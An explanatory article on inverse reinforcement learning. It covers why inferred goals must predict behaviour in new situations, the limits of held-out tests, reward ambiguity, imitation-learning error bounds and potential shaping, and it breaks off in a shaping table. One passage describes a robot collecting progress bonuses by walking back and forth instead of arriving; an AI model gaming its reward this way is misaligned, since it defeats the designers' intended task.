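# Why inferred goals must predict behaviour in new situations, while behaviour predictors need only fit familiar ones

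## What is the difference between a model of an agent's goals and a model of its behaviour?

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a driver, a rat in a maze or a chess program. A behaviour predictor maps a situation to the action the agent will probably take, without representing what the agent wants. A goal model combines an estimate of what the agent wants with an assumption about how wants turn into actions, and derives its predictions from both. In familiar situations, the two models may make the same predictions.

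A commuter drives from home to her office. At the junction near her house she can turn left for the bridge (20 minutes to the office), go straight on to the ring road (30 minutes) or turn right through the village (40 minutes). A neighbour has watched her on 200 mornings and seen her turn left on about 190 of them. He can model her behaviour with the rule "she turns left", which is right about 19 times in 20. He can also infer her goal, which is to reach her office with as little driving as possible. If the council then closes the bridge, the rule still predicts that she will turn left, but the inferred goal, combined with a map of the open roads, predicts that she will take the ring road.

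Her goal alone does not always predict her route. If nobody has told her about the closure, she will turn left on the first morning whatever her goal. A behaviour predictor can also be more complex than a one-line rule. If the bridge had been closed on thirty of the 200 mornings, a table that recorded the state of the bridge would show her taking the ring road on those days. But the table cannot predict how she will respond to a kind of change that never occurred while the neighbour was watching.

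### The parts of a goal model

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the Markov decision process as by far the most popular framework for modelling an observed agent. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the commuter's location, the time and which roads are open. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turning left. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is her rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state, so a behaviour predictor estimates her policy. A *reward function* represents her goal by assigning a number to each state, action or outcome according to how much it is worth to her. The commuter's might be minus one for each minute of driving and zero once she reaches the office.

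In these terms, closing the bridge changes the transition dynamics but not her reward function. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) insist on this distinction in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travel. Which roads connect is a fact about the environment, and a legal prohibition need not mean that the traveller dislikes what is prohibited. A modeller who recorded the closure as an aversion to bridges would wrongly predict that she would keep avoiding the bridge after it reopened.

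A reward function predicts behaviour only when combined with a *decision model*, an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common ones: the agent always acts optimally; the agent is "Boltzmann rational", meaning it chooses noisily but favours better actions; or the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, called causal entropy maximisation. They add that the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is much more complex than any of these. A decision model also has to account for what the agent knows. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inferring goals, describe someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. If our decision model assumed that everyone has full knowledge, we would infer that this person wanted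 a walk.

Noisy choice usually takes the form of the *softmax* rule, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards. The sum runs over every action b available in that state. β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches always choosing the best one (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Suppose the value of each turn is minus the minutes of driving it leads to, and β is 0.3 per minute. With the bridge closed, turning left means driving to the barrier, coming back and going round by the ring road, which takes 55 minutes in all.

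| Turn at the junction | Minutes, bridge open | Probability | Minutes, bridge closed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (bridge) | 20 | 95.0% | 55 | 0.05% |
| Straight on (ring road) | 30 | 4.7% | 30 | 95.2% |
| Right (village) | 40 | 0.2% | 40 | 4.7% |

Both halves of the table use the same reward function and β. Only the dynamics differ, and this changes the values. With a β of 0.1, the open-bridge probabilities would have been 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the neighbour's record of 190 mornings out of 200 is evidence of both her consistency and her taste for short drives.

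Tran and colleagues list three possible meanings of the noise in the formula: variation in what the traveller wants that the analyst cannot see, imprecision in how she chooses, and a term the modeller adds for mathematical convenience. They warn that each implies different predictions once circumstances change. For example, better road signs might make a difference to the commuter's ten unusual mornings if those were lapses of attention, but would make no difference if they were errands.

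*Regret* is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy, judged by the true reward. A car that went on copying the commuter's old habit after the closure would take 55 minutes where 30 would do, a regret of 25 minutes every morning. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the measure to inferred goals, under the name of suboptimality:

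regret(r, P) = V*_P(r_true) − V_P^π(r_true)

V*_P(r_true) is the most true reward that any policy can earn under dynamics P, and π is the policy that would be best under P if the inferred reward r were the true one. The measure takes the worst case over a set of dynamics, so an inferred goal does well only if acting on it would do well under all of them. Arora and Doshi explain that counting matching actions is a poor substitute because two policies can agree in every state but one, and that one state may decide whether the task succeeds. However, the measure requires knowing the true reward, which mostly confines it to experiments whose designers wrote the reward themselves.

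### Fitting actions, or inferring rewards

*Behavioural cloning* fits the policy directly. The modeller collects pairs of states and actions and uses ordinary supervised learning to train a predictor, often a neural network, to give high probability to the action the agent took in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and stresses that it requires only state–action pairs. Cloning also captures skills that are hard to write down as a goal, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. However, the cloned policy can fail when it acts for itself. A slightly misaligned grasp produces a view of the cup that appears in none of the demonstrations, so the next action is a guess. A low error on recorded actions therefore does not guarantee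 that the robot will pick up the cup.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works backwards from actions to reward. Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a great deal of it; IRL takes the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to the online forum LessWrong, partly because people and animals have no reward function that anyone can inspect. Steinhardt and Evans give the Bayesian version of the method. The modeller starts from known states, actions and transition dynamics, and gives each candidate reward function R a prior probability. For each candidate the modeller works out the policy that the decision model implies, reads off the probability of every action the agent took, and multiplies these together:

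P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

Candidate reward functions gain weight if they made the observed actions likely. The neighbour's 200 mornings rule out "she avoids bridges" but not "she minimises driving time". To predict what the commuter will do after the closure, the modeller keeps the remaining reward function, puts in the new dynamics and computes a new policy. This takes more work than cloning, because someone has to supply the dynamics and the decision model, and computing a policy for each candidate is hard in all but simple cases.

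IRL and behavioural cloning can run on the same records. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), for instance, applies both to GPS traces from taxis in Shanghai.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

*Held-out data* come from the same source as the data used to fit a model, but the modeller keeps them back for testing. The neighbour could build his model on 150 mornings and check it against the other 50. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model's data came from and the situations it is used in. A cloned policy can cause this shift through its own actions, as with the cup, or the world can change around it. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a cloned policy may predict very well in its training domain and still be brittle under such changes, because it relies on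 correlations that may not persist. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of the environment that leaves the rest as it was. Closing the bridge is much closer to an intervention than a week of snow, which slows every road at once and keeps some drivers at home. But the closure still affects other roads, because the bridge's traffic has to go somewhere. Tran and colleagues point out that when travellers delay one another, a model of a single traveller must be combined with a model of congestion.

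The same review sets out which evidence each kind of claim needs. Testing a model on held-out trips measures how well it predicts the same population on the same network. Testing it in a different domain shows whether it transfers. To show that a model has recovered a person's preferences, the modeller needs interventions, or data from a process whose true parameters are known.

Predictions about changed conditions are often called *counterfactual* predictions, and the word has two senses. In the strict causal sense, a counterfactual concerns one particular case. For example, if the commuter took the bridge last Tuesday and arrived late, would she have been on time by the ring road? Answering requires holding fixed everything else about that Tuesday, including whatever made the bridge slow. The broad sense comes from Steinhardt's essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, which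 argues that a model can fit the situations in the data well and still wrongly estimate what lies behind them. Steinhardt uses "counterfactual reasoning" to mean making good predictions across a wide variety of worlds that could exist, as well as in the actual one. He treats causal reasoning as one type of it, though a commenter on the essay objected that the two overlap and that neither contains the other. From here on the word has the broad sense, so a counterfactual prediction is a prediction of what the agent would do in circumstances other than those observed.

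### What an inferred goal is for

People infer an agent's goals to predict how it will behave in a new setting, to act on its behalf, or to judge whether it is safe to deploy.

Forecasting is the most obvious use for a model of an agent's goals. Arora and Doshi's examples include predicting the routes of taxis, the movements of pedestrians, and the behaviour of a driver in the next lane when a self-driving car has to merge into heavy traffic. A forecaster who expects conditions to stay the same can rely on past behaviour, but predicting a commuter's route after a bridge closes or a new toll is introduced requires knowing where the commuter is going.

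A helper acting on someone's behalf faces conditions that were not observed, even if the outside world hasn't changed, because the helper is a different agent. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known early application in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the resulting reward function to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Steinhardt and Evans point out that people and AI systems face very different tasks and have different actions open to them. Software that books the commuter's travel may consider trains she has never taken, and the neighbour's notebook contains nothing about what she would do on a platform.

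Helping someone also demands more of an inferred goal than predicting their behaviour does. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of altered circumstances. But an assistant that offered him cigarettes because of this theory might still be serving him badly, since he may smoke out of addiction and place little value on it. On this view, a goal model can pass every behavioural test and still be the wrong guide for helping someone.

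The difference also matters when a firm decides whether to deploy a system. Suppose a firm has tested a delivery robot in its own yard and is about to send it into streets with children, dogs and no engineer. A record of the robot's behaviour would be enough if the tests had covered every condition in the streets, but tests seldom come close to that. The firm would therefore like to know what goal the robot is pursuing, so that it can predict what the robot would do in a street it has never entered.

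This argument depends on the idea that the goal stays useful where the habit fails. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the idea its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They call the reward function, as opposed to the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In the commuter's case, a destination and a price per minute replace a list of turns at every junction, at every hour, under every pattern of closures. Arora and Doshi explain why the reward function transfers better. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transition dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function, however, carries over as it is and may only need extending to cover new states.

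Later authors state the claim more cautiously. Villin and colleagues write that a reward can transfer to unseen dynamics "in principle". *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes it as something researchers believe about IRL, and asks whether a reward function learned from one car in one city could really train another car in another city. The main reason for doubt, which Ng and Russell themselves noted, is that many different reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal.

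## Why does accuracy on held-out data certify a behaviour predictor but not a goal?

Because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a modeller who has inferred one needs a way to check it. In machine learning the usual check is a test on held-out data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data in this way as the one simple trick on which the field turns. The trick works well for behaviour predictors. For goals it leaves a gap, and the argument for this has five steps:

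1. A held-out test measures how well a model predicts in situations from the same source as its training data.
2. If two goal models give every action the same probability in all of those situations, they get the same score, however large the test.
3. Two such models can still disagree about situations from a different source.
4. People infer goals mainly to predict, help or judge an agent in situations where nobody has yet observed it.
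5. So a good held-out score justifies using a behaviour predictor under familiar conditions, but it does not show that a goal model will be right where people need it.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a modeller has finished a model of someone's choices and tries it on 10,000 further choices. It gets some share of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far this share is likely to be from the model's true error rate, meaning the share it would get wrong if the test went on for ever. For n independent test choices,

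P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

When n is 10,000, the right-hand side is 5% at t = 0.0136. So if the model gets 8% of the test choices wrong, the modeller can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between about 6.6% and 9.4%. She doesn't need to know anything about the person or how the model works, and the guarantee is the same for a one-line rule as for an enormous neural network.

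The guarantee requires the test choices to be independent. If the 10,000 choices came from 100 people who each did the same thing every time, the test would contain only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be about 14 percentage points. The modeller must also settle on the model before she looks at the test data. If she tries fifty versions on the same held-out choices and keeps the best, its score will probably overstate its accuracy.

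Most importantly, the true error rate is an average over the same source of situations that the test came from. The commuter's neighbour, who held out 50 mornings, has a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Holding out ten thousand mornings would reduce it to 1.4, but he still wouldn't know what she does when the bridge closes.

### A drinks machine with two buttons

A drinks machine in an office has two buttons. The left button gives tea and the right button gives coffee. A modeller watches one employee use it and considers two goals he might have. Under goal A, tea is worth 1 to him and coffee 0. Under goal B, he doesn't care what he drinks, but pressing the left button is worth 1 and pressing the right button 0, perhaps out of superstition. If he chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1, both goals imply the same probability:

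P(left) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 73.1%

The modeller scores each goal by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action he took. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. Someone who gave each button 50% every time would score 0.693. Both goals score 0.313 when he presses left and 1.313 when he presses right, so on average they score

0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 = 0.582 nats per choice

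They will get the same score on any held-out data from this machine, because they give the same probability to every press. For the same reason, a Bayesian modeller learns nothing about which goal is right. If she started out thinking A twice as likely as B, she will still think so after a million presses.

Now a technician swaps the drinks so that the left button gives coffee, and tells the employee. If A is his true goal, he will press left only 26.9% of the time. Goal B still implies that he will press left 73.1% of the time, so its average score becomes 0.269 × 0.313 + 0.731 × 1.313 = 1.044.

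| Model | "Left" before the swap | Score before | "Left" after the swap | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A (true) | 73.1% | 0.582 | 26.9% | 0.582 |
| Goal B | 73.1% | 0.582 | 73.1% | 1.044 |
| Behaviour predictor that knows only the buttons | 73.1% | 0.582 | 73.1% | 1.044 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 0.693 |

Goal B now does worse than a coin toss. A modeller who had kept both goals at even odds would do exactly as well as a coin toss on the first press after the swap, since the two predictions average 50%. She would quickly do better, because each press of the right button multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.718, and each press of the left button divides them by the same amount. After seven right presses and three left, the odds would be about 55 to 1 in favour of A.

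The held-out test certified both the behaviour predictor and goal B for the machine as it was, and both fail in the same way after the swap. Someone who orders supplies for the original machine can rely on either. Goal B becomes a problem when someone uses it to predict what the employee will want in a new situation, as goals are supposed to allow. For example, a colleague who offers to fetch him a drink from the café next door needs to know whether he likes tea, which the test did not show.

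Held-out data can still rule out some goals. Given the same decision model, a goal in which coffee is worth 1 and tea 0 implies that he presses left 26.9% of the time, and a few dozen presses would be enough to rule it out. Theorems on reward ambiguity show that the set of goals that still fit is usually far larger than two.

### When every model in the family is wrong

In the office example, the true goal was among the candidates, but the data could not distinguish it from the others. Steinhardt discusses cases where the truth isn't among the candidates. He treats a goal as a *latent variable*, a part of the model that never appears in the data. The modeller can only choose the parameters that best predict the data.

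Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, and mis-specified if none does. With a well-specified model and enough data, choosing the parameters that predict best will recover the true ones, subject to some technical conditions. With a mis-specified model, it is not clear what the true parameters would be. One could define them as the ones that predict best, but he points out that these may predict badly in very different settings.

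His illustration is a straight line fitted to part of a quadratic curve. Suppose, for example, that the true relationship is y = x² and the data cover x from 0 to 1. The best straight line is y = x − 0.17, which is typically off by about 0.07, including on held-out points from the same range. But at x = 3 the line gives 2.83, while the curve gives 9. If the data had covered x from 2 to 3 instead, the best line would have been y = 5x − 6.17, which is no better a guide to the rest of the curve.

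More data from the same range doesn't fix this error, because the model only estimates the wrong line more precisely. This differs from overfitting, where a model fits the noise because it has too little data, and more data fixes the problem.

In an example from Steinhardt, a modeller infers people's tastes from what they buy but has no record of the weather, and people want cold drinks on warm days. If something else in her data rises and falls with the temperature, her model may attribute the demand for cold drinks to that. Its estimates of everybody's tastes may instead become less certain, or the values it assigns to the drinks may move closer together, so that random choice can account for the variation. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all these in practice. The model could still predict ordinary sales well, but the variable she calls "the utility function" would be a biased estimate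 of what people want, and a forecast of what they would buy if the shop changed its range would also be biased.

Economists have long worked with mis-specified models, and Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, call mis-specification the norm. They explain that when a model is wrong, different methods no longer estimate the same quantity. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines errors in the decision model, including wrong values for parameters such as the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. It concludes that very mild mis-specification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. It also notes that a modeller who only wants to imitate an expert does not need the inferred preferences to match the expert's real ones.

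### Narrow data and wrong models need different remedies

These two failures are easy to confuse, because both produce a model that passes its held-out test and then fails. The drinks machine shows that plentiful data can mislead even a well-specified model if they are not rich enough. Its data are unlimited, and the model family includes the true goal, the correct β and the correct choice rule, but the data still cannot separate A from B. The machine violates one of the technical conditions in Steinhardt's result, that different parameters must imply different predictions on the data. It is also a counterexample to part of an argument by one reader of Steinhardt's essay, who held that the problem always lies in the data. The reader claimed that too little data can mislead even a well-specified model, but that plentiful data that are not rich enough mislead only a mis-specified one, and the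 machine refutes the second claim.

When the data are too narrow to distinguish rival goals, the modeller has to observe the agent in a situation where those goals would lead to different behaviour. The technician allowed her to do this, and no change to her model would have helped without it. In the example of the line and the quadratic, data from a wider range would show that the line is wrong, but no other straight line would fit them either, so the modeller also has to change the family of models.

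Another reader suggested that a sufficiently capable learner would fix this itself by detecting the curve in the data, trying other kinds of model and settling on the quadratic. That may well be right for curves, if the data are precise enough to show the bend. It is much more doubtful for people, and a commenter on the essay asked whether a well-specified model of a human being is possible at all without modelling every neuron. Flexibility also makes narrow data a bigger problem, because a learner that considers more kinds of goal will find more that fit the data.

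Steinhardt and Evans give online services as a realistic case of narrow data, because their records of individual users are long but cover only what those users do online. If a student read course notes on most days for a term, the record would include all of that reading but mostly omit the exam, the pass mark and the internship that followed. Someone inferring her goals from the record would have a lot of evidence about her reading but very little about why she did it.

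### Ninety-nine dull days, and a late paper

The student's case also shows why long-term goals are especially hard to confirm by counting correct predictions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model with her real goal and a correct account of how the work leads to it would be right every day, but even a small error in that account could bring it below 99%. A modeller who picked the more accurate model would then pick the wrong goal. If a shortcut to the result became available, a model with that goal would predict that she keeps doing the boring work.

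Both causes of failure contribute here. The data are narrow because the two goals disagree on only one day in a hundred. Those days would be enough to separate the goals if the rest of the model were perfect. But the model is slightly wrong, and its small daily errors can outweigh the evidence from the days when the goals disagree.

The decision model can go wrong in many ways. Steinhardt and Evans mention people who keep forgetting their passwords and have to reset them. A model that assumes perfect memory might infer that these people like resetting passwords. Steinhardt and Evans' most detailed example is procrastination.

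Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can wait, which takes no effort, or do the work, which takes 1 unit of effort and earns her a reward R, less a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The modeller knows how much effort the work takes and wants to infer R. Alice cares about the paper but writes it on the last possible day, as people often do. If she were fully rational, she would do the work on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. So if the modeller assumes she is fully rational and sees her wait on the first day, he will wrongly infer that the paper is worth less to her than the effort.

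Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two decision models. The first assumes that she chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The second also includes the possibility that she is a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone who gives so much extra weight to immediate costs that work always looks better tomorrow than today. After Alice had waited six days, the first model gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she wrote it on day nine, that model's estimate of R jumped back almost to its value before day one, because the model now attributed her whole record to noise. The second model never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

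Here the modeller watched Alice for the entire period, including the deadline, and the standard assumption about noisy choice alone made the inference wrong. The wider decision model fixed this mistake by including procrastination, but somebody had to think of that first, and nobody has a complete list of the ways people depart from optimal choice.

### Would a finer score find the true goal?

Counting right and wrong predictions is crude, and Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a better score would have favoured the true goal. Somebody studying for an exam goes over past papers, skips the chapters that won't come up and works harder as the date approaches. The description "do a boring task" leaves out these details, but a model with the right goal could predict them and would score better for it on a measure such as log loss.

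Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable, but reply with a case from linguistics in which the same expectation failed. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside phrases, so one would expect a model that builds such trees to predict the next word better than an *n-gram* model, which looks only at the last few words. But when they wrote, in 2017, the models with the best log scores essentially treated language as a string of words, and models with explicit trees had done worse or had not been widely adopted. They argue that the tree structure affects the next word only in uncommon sentences, with long or nested dependencies, so getting it right adds little to the average score. They think it plausible that a correct account of someone's plans would add just as little.

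The analogy doesn't show how often the same thing would happen with goals. But log loss can favour a false goal over the true one even in the example of the hundred days. Suppose the model in which she likes boring tasks gives boring work a probability of 99% every day. Its loss is 0.01 nats on each of the first 99 days and 4.6 on the last, about 5.6 in all. The model with the true goal gives the right action the highest probability every day, but that probability is only 94% because the modeller has slightly overestimated how erratic she is. Its total loss is 6.2, which is worse, even though it predicts all 100 days correctly and the other model predicts 99. At 95% it would have done better on both measures.

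In the drinks machine example, a finer score can't distinguish the two goals, because they give identical probabilities and so get the same score under every scoring rule. A more detailed record of the employee's behaviour might help. If the employee regularly pressed left and then poured the tea away, that would be evidence for goal B. The objection is therefore strongest when it recommends recording more of what the agent does, including what happens after the choice.

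Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. For the hundred days, this would mean giving most of the weight to day 100. But a modeller needs some idea of the goal before she can tell which days to weight most heavily.

### Prediction across many possible worlds

Steinhardt proposes to keep prediction as the standard but widen it. On his criterion, an inferred value of a latent variable is good if it makes good predictions on many counterfactual test distributions as well as on the one that supplied the data. Goal A meets this standard for the drinks machine before and after the swap, and goal B does not. Each straight line meets it only if we restrict the test to the part of the curve that the line was drawn from. The inferred goal has to get right every feature of the true goal that would affect the agent's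 actions in any of the worlds considered, but it doesn't have to match reality in other respects.

The criterion has two gaps. The first, which Steinhardt admits, is that we typically don't observe the counterfactuals, so it is unclear how to train a model to do well on them. A modeller can stage a few, as the technician did by accident, but for the rest she has to rely on a model of what would happen, and that model may be wrong too. One commenter on the essay similarly could not see how counterfactuals avoid mis-specification, since anyone estimating a counterfactual has to worry about specifying the model correctly.

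The second gap is that someone has to decide which counterfactuals to consider. Steinhardt's guarantee covers only interventions that lead to one of the distributions considered, which he loosely describes as those a reasonable counterfactual could capture. Testers could try the drinks machine in a hundred altered offices, repainting the walls, changing the cups, moving the machine to another floor and running the test at night. If the left button gave tea in every office, goal B would get the same marks as goal A on all hundred tests. The number of tests matters less than whether the rival goals predict different behaviour in at least one of them, and to choose such a test, the testers must already have thought of the rival goal.

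Steinhardt sees some promise in conversation as an easy source of test worlds, and praises the Turing test because its judge can describe a hypothetical situation to a hidden machine and ask for a response. Most benchmarks, by contrast, repeat one type of prediction on one fixed distribution. However, people do not always do what they say they would do.

Choosing the counterfactuals is even harder when the aim is to help a person and not just to predict what they will do, because Bob, the smoker, would go on smoking in most of them. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to give special weight to choices people make after reflection, when they have taken advice, thought for a long time or tried out the options. This would at least provide a principle for deciding which counterfactuals count, but they describe turning it into a workable and safe algorithm as an open problem.

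### When the predictor starts to act

So far the behaviour predictor has only made predictions, without acting on them. When a cloned policy chooses the actions, it can end up in unfamiliar situations of its own making, as the robot did with the wet cup. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how serious this can be.

Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the earlier result as follows, where J is the expected total cost, π the cloned policy and π* the expert's:

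J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square arises because one mistake can affect every later step. Over T steps, the policy has at most a Tε chance of leaving the expert's path. Once it has left, it may be in situations that no demonstration covered, and it can incur the maximum loss on each of the at most T remaining steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, a passive predictor of the expert's actions would make one mistake on average. The bound for a policy that acts is 100 extra units of loss, which is the most the task allows, so the held-out score doesn't guarantee anything about how well the policy will perform.

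Ross and colleagues report that this bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. A game in the lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*, shows how. There are two buttons, 0 and 1, and in each round the player sees a picture of one of these digits. In the first round, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, a picture of 0 means that the correct button is the same as last time, and a picture of 1 means that it is the other one. An expert who never slips can follow this rule by remembering what he last pressed. A learner that copies his rule also goes by its own last press, so a single slip makes every later press wrong until a second slip cancels the first. The expert's record contains no slips, so it has no examples of how to recover from one. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for a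 sequence task of this type. For 100 rounds and a 1% error rate, it gives about 29 expected mistakes.

Mistakes are easier to correct in most tasks. A driver who drifts a little towards the kerb, for example, can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action adds at most u to the total penalty when the expert takes over afterwards, the policy's extra penalty is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length T. But ε must then be the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, which the expert's demonstrations don't provide.

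Their method for bringing it down is called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The modeller trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations and lets it act. She then asks the expert what he would have done in each situation the policy reached, adds his answers to the data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier approaches. DAgger makes the situations that a policy reaches by mistake familiar by adding them to the training data. A goal model offers another way to recover from mistakes, since a correct goal and a map of the roads are enough to work out a route from anywhere, including from a wrong turning.

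For more than a decade the quadratic bound was the standard reason for distrusting cloned policies. Foster, Block and Misra reopened the question in 2024. According to Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, that analysis showed that cloning can avoid the build-up of errors entirely, on two conditions. The modeller must train the policy with log loss, and the family of policies must contain the expert's own. If the family has |Π| members and the modeller has n complete demonstrations, then with probability 1 − δ the learned policy satisfies

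D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, applied to whole sequences of actions. If we rate each complete performance on a scale from 0 to 1, the copy's average rating falls short of the expert's by at most D. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. This limit is the same for ten steps as for ten thousand, as long as longer tasks don't require more candidate policies. Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments, some on Atari games, in which the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

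This is consistent with the 2010 theorem. Ross and Bagnell worked out how much harm a given error rate per step could do. Foster, Block and Misra instead asked how small the error over a whole performance becomes as demonstrations accumulate. If the expert's policy is in the family, enough demonstrations will make that error as small as the modeller likes.

But the expert's policy is often not in the family. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of an expert whose choices depend on everything that has happened so far, while the learner sees only the present situation. They prove that cloning with log loss can then again produce errors that grow with the length of the task, even when the family contains a policy that would have done well throughout. They also show that changing the loss doesn't remove the problem, because any method that adds up a loss step by step can do worse than the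 best policy in the family by a factor proportional to T. A method that avoids this exists in theory, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Their results also cover language models trained to predict the next word, which they treat as a special case of cloning.

Mis-specification is therefore a problem for behaviour predictors as well as goals, once the predictors act. A policy that agrees with the expert on 99% of held-out steps might make one mistake or 29 in the next hundred steps it takes itself. The held-out score is the same in both cases, so the modeller has to run the policy and count its mistakes.

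## How many different goals fit the same behaviour?

Two goals fitted the record of the drinks machine equally well. In general, infinitely many goals fit the same behaviour, even if the modeller has watched the agent for ever and knows exactly how it turns rewards into actions.

The most trivial of these goals is the zero reward, which assigns zero to every outcome. Every policy is optimal under it, because all policies receive the same reward. A modeller who assumes only that the commuter never makes a bad turn can therefore explain her 200 mornings, or any other 200, by supposing that she wants nothing. Softmax choice rules this out, because a commuter who wanted nothing would take all three turnings equally often.

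Rescaling is harder to rule out. If every reward doubles, the best policy stays the same. The softmax probabilities change, but the formula contains only the product of β and the values, so a modeller who doesn't already know β cannot distinguish a doubled reward from a doubled β. This rarely matters, since a helper who maximised the doubled reward would do the same things. Adding a constant to the reward for every step is also harmless in a task that never ends, but it can change the best policy in a task that does. The commuter loses 1 for each minute of driving, so if we added 2 per minute, she would gain 1 per minute and want the longest route she could find.

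### Potential shaping

Much larger changes to a reward function can leave the agent's choices as they were. One kind comes from attempts to speed up learning. A robot that earns a reward only at its destination may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so its designers add bonuses for progress. But if it gains a bonus for each step towards the destination and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect more by walking back and forth than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in such schemes to bonuses of the wrong form. The safe form is *potential shaping*:

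R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and γ is the discount, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Φ is the potential, which can be any assignment of numbers to states. The agent receives the (discounted) potential of each state it enters and pays it back when it leaves. Along a path from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, the extra terms add up to

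[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the task ends at s₃, where the potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. (In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero.) The total reward of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the paths keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can make an inferior policy look best unless we assume more about the environment.

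This works only if the modeller writes the shaped reward in the right form. Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9 chooses between action a, which leads to state X, and action b, which leads to state Y. The true reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y, and then the episode ends. If X has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering X and subtracts 5 for leaving it. If the modeller assigns these amounts to state-action pairs, the shaped reward is 4.5 for a, 0 for b, 1 − 5 = −4 in X and 0 in Y. Action a is then worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 and action b is worth 0, the same as under the true reward.

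Then somebody swaps the destinations, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X.

| Reward function | Value of a, before | Value of b, before | Value of a, after | Value of b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped, written on states and actions | 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 | −3.6 |
| Shaped, written on transitions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

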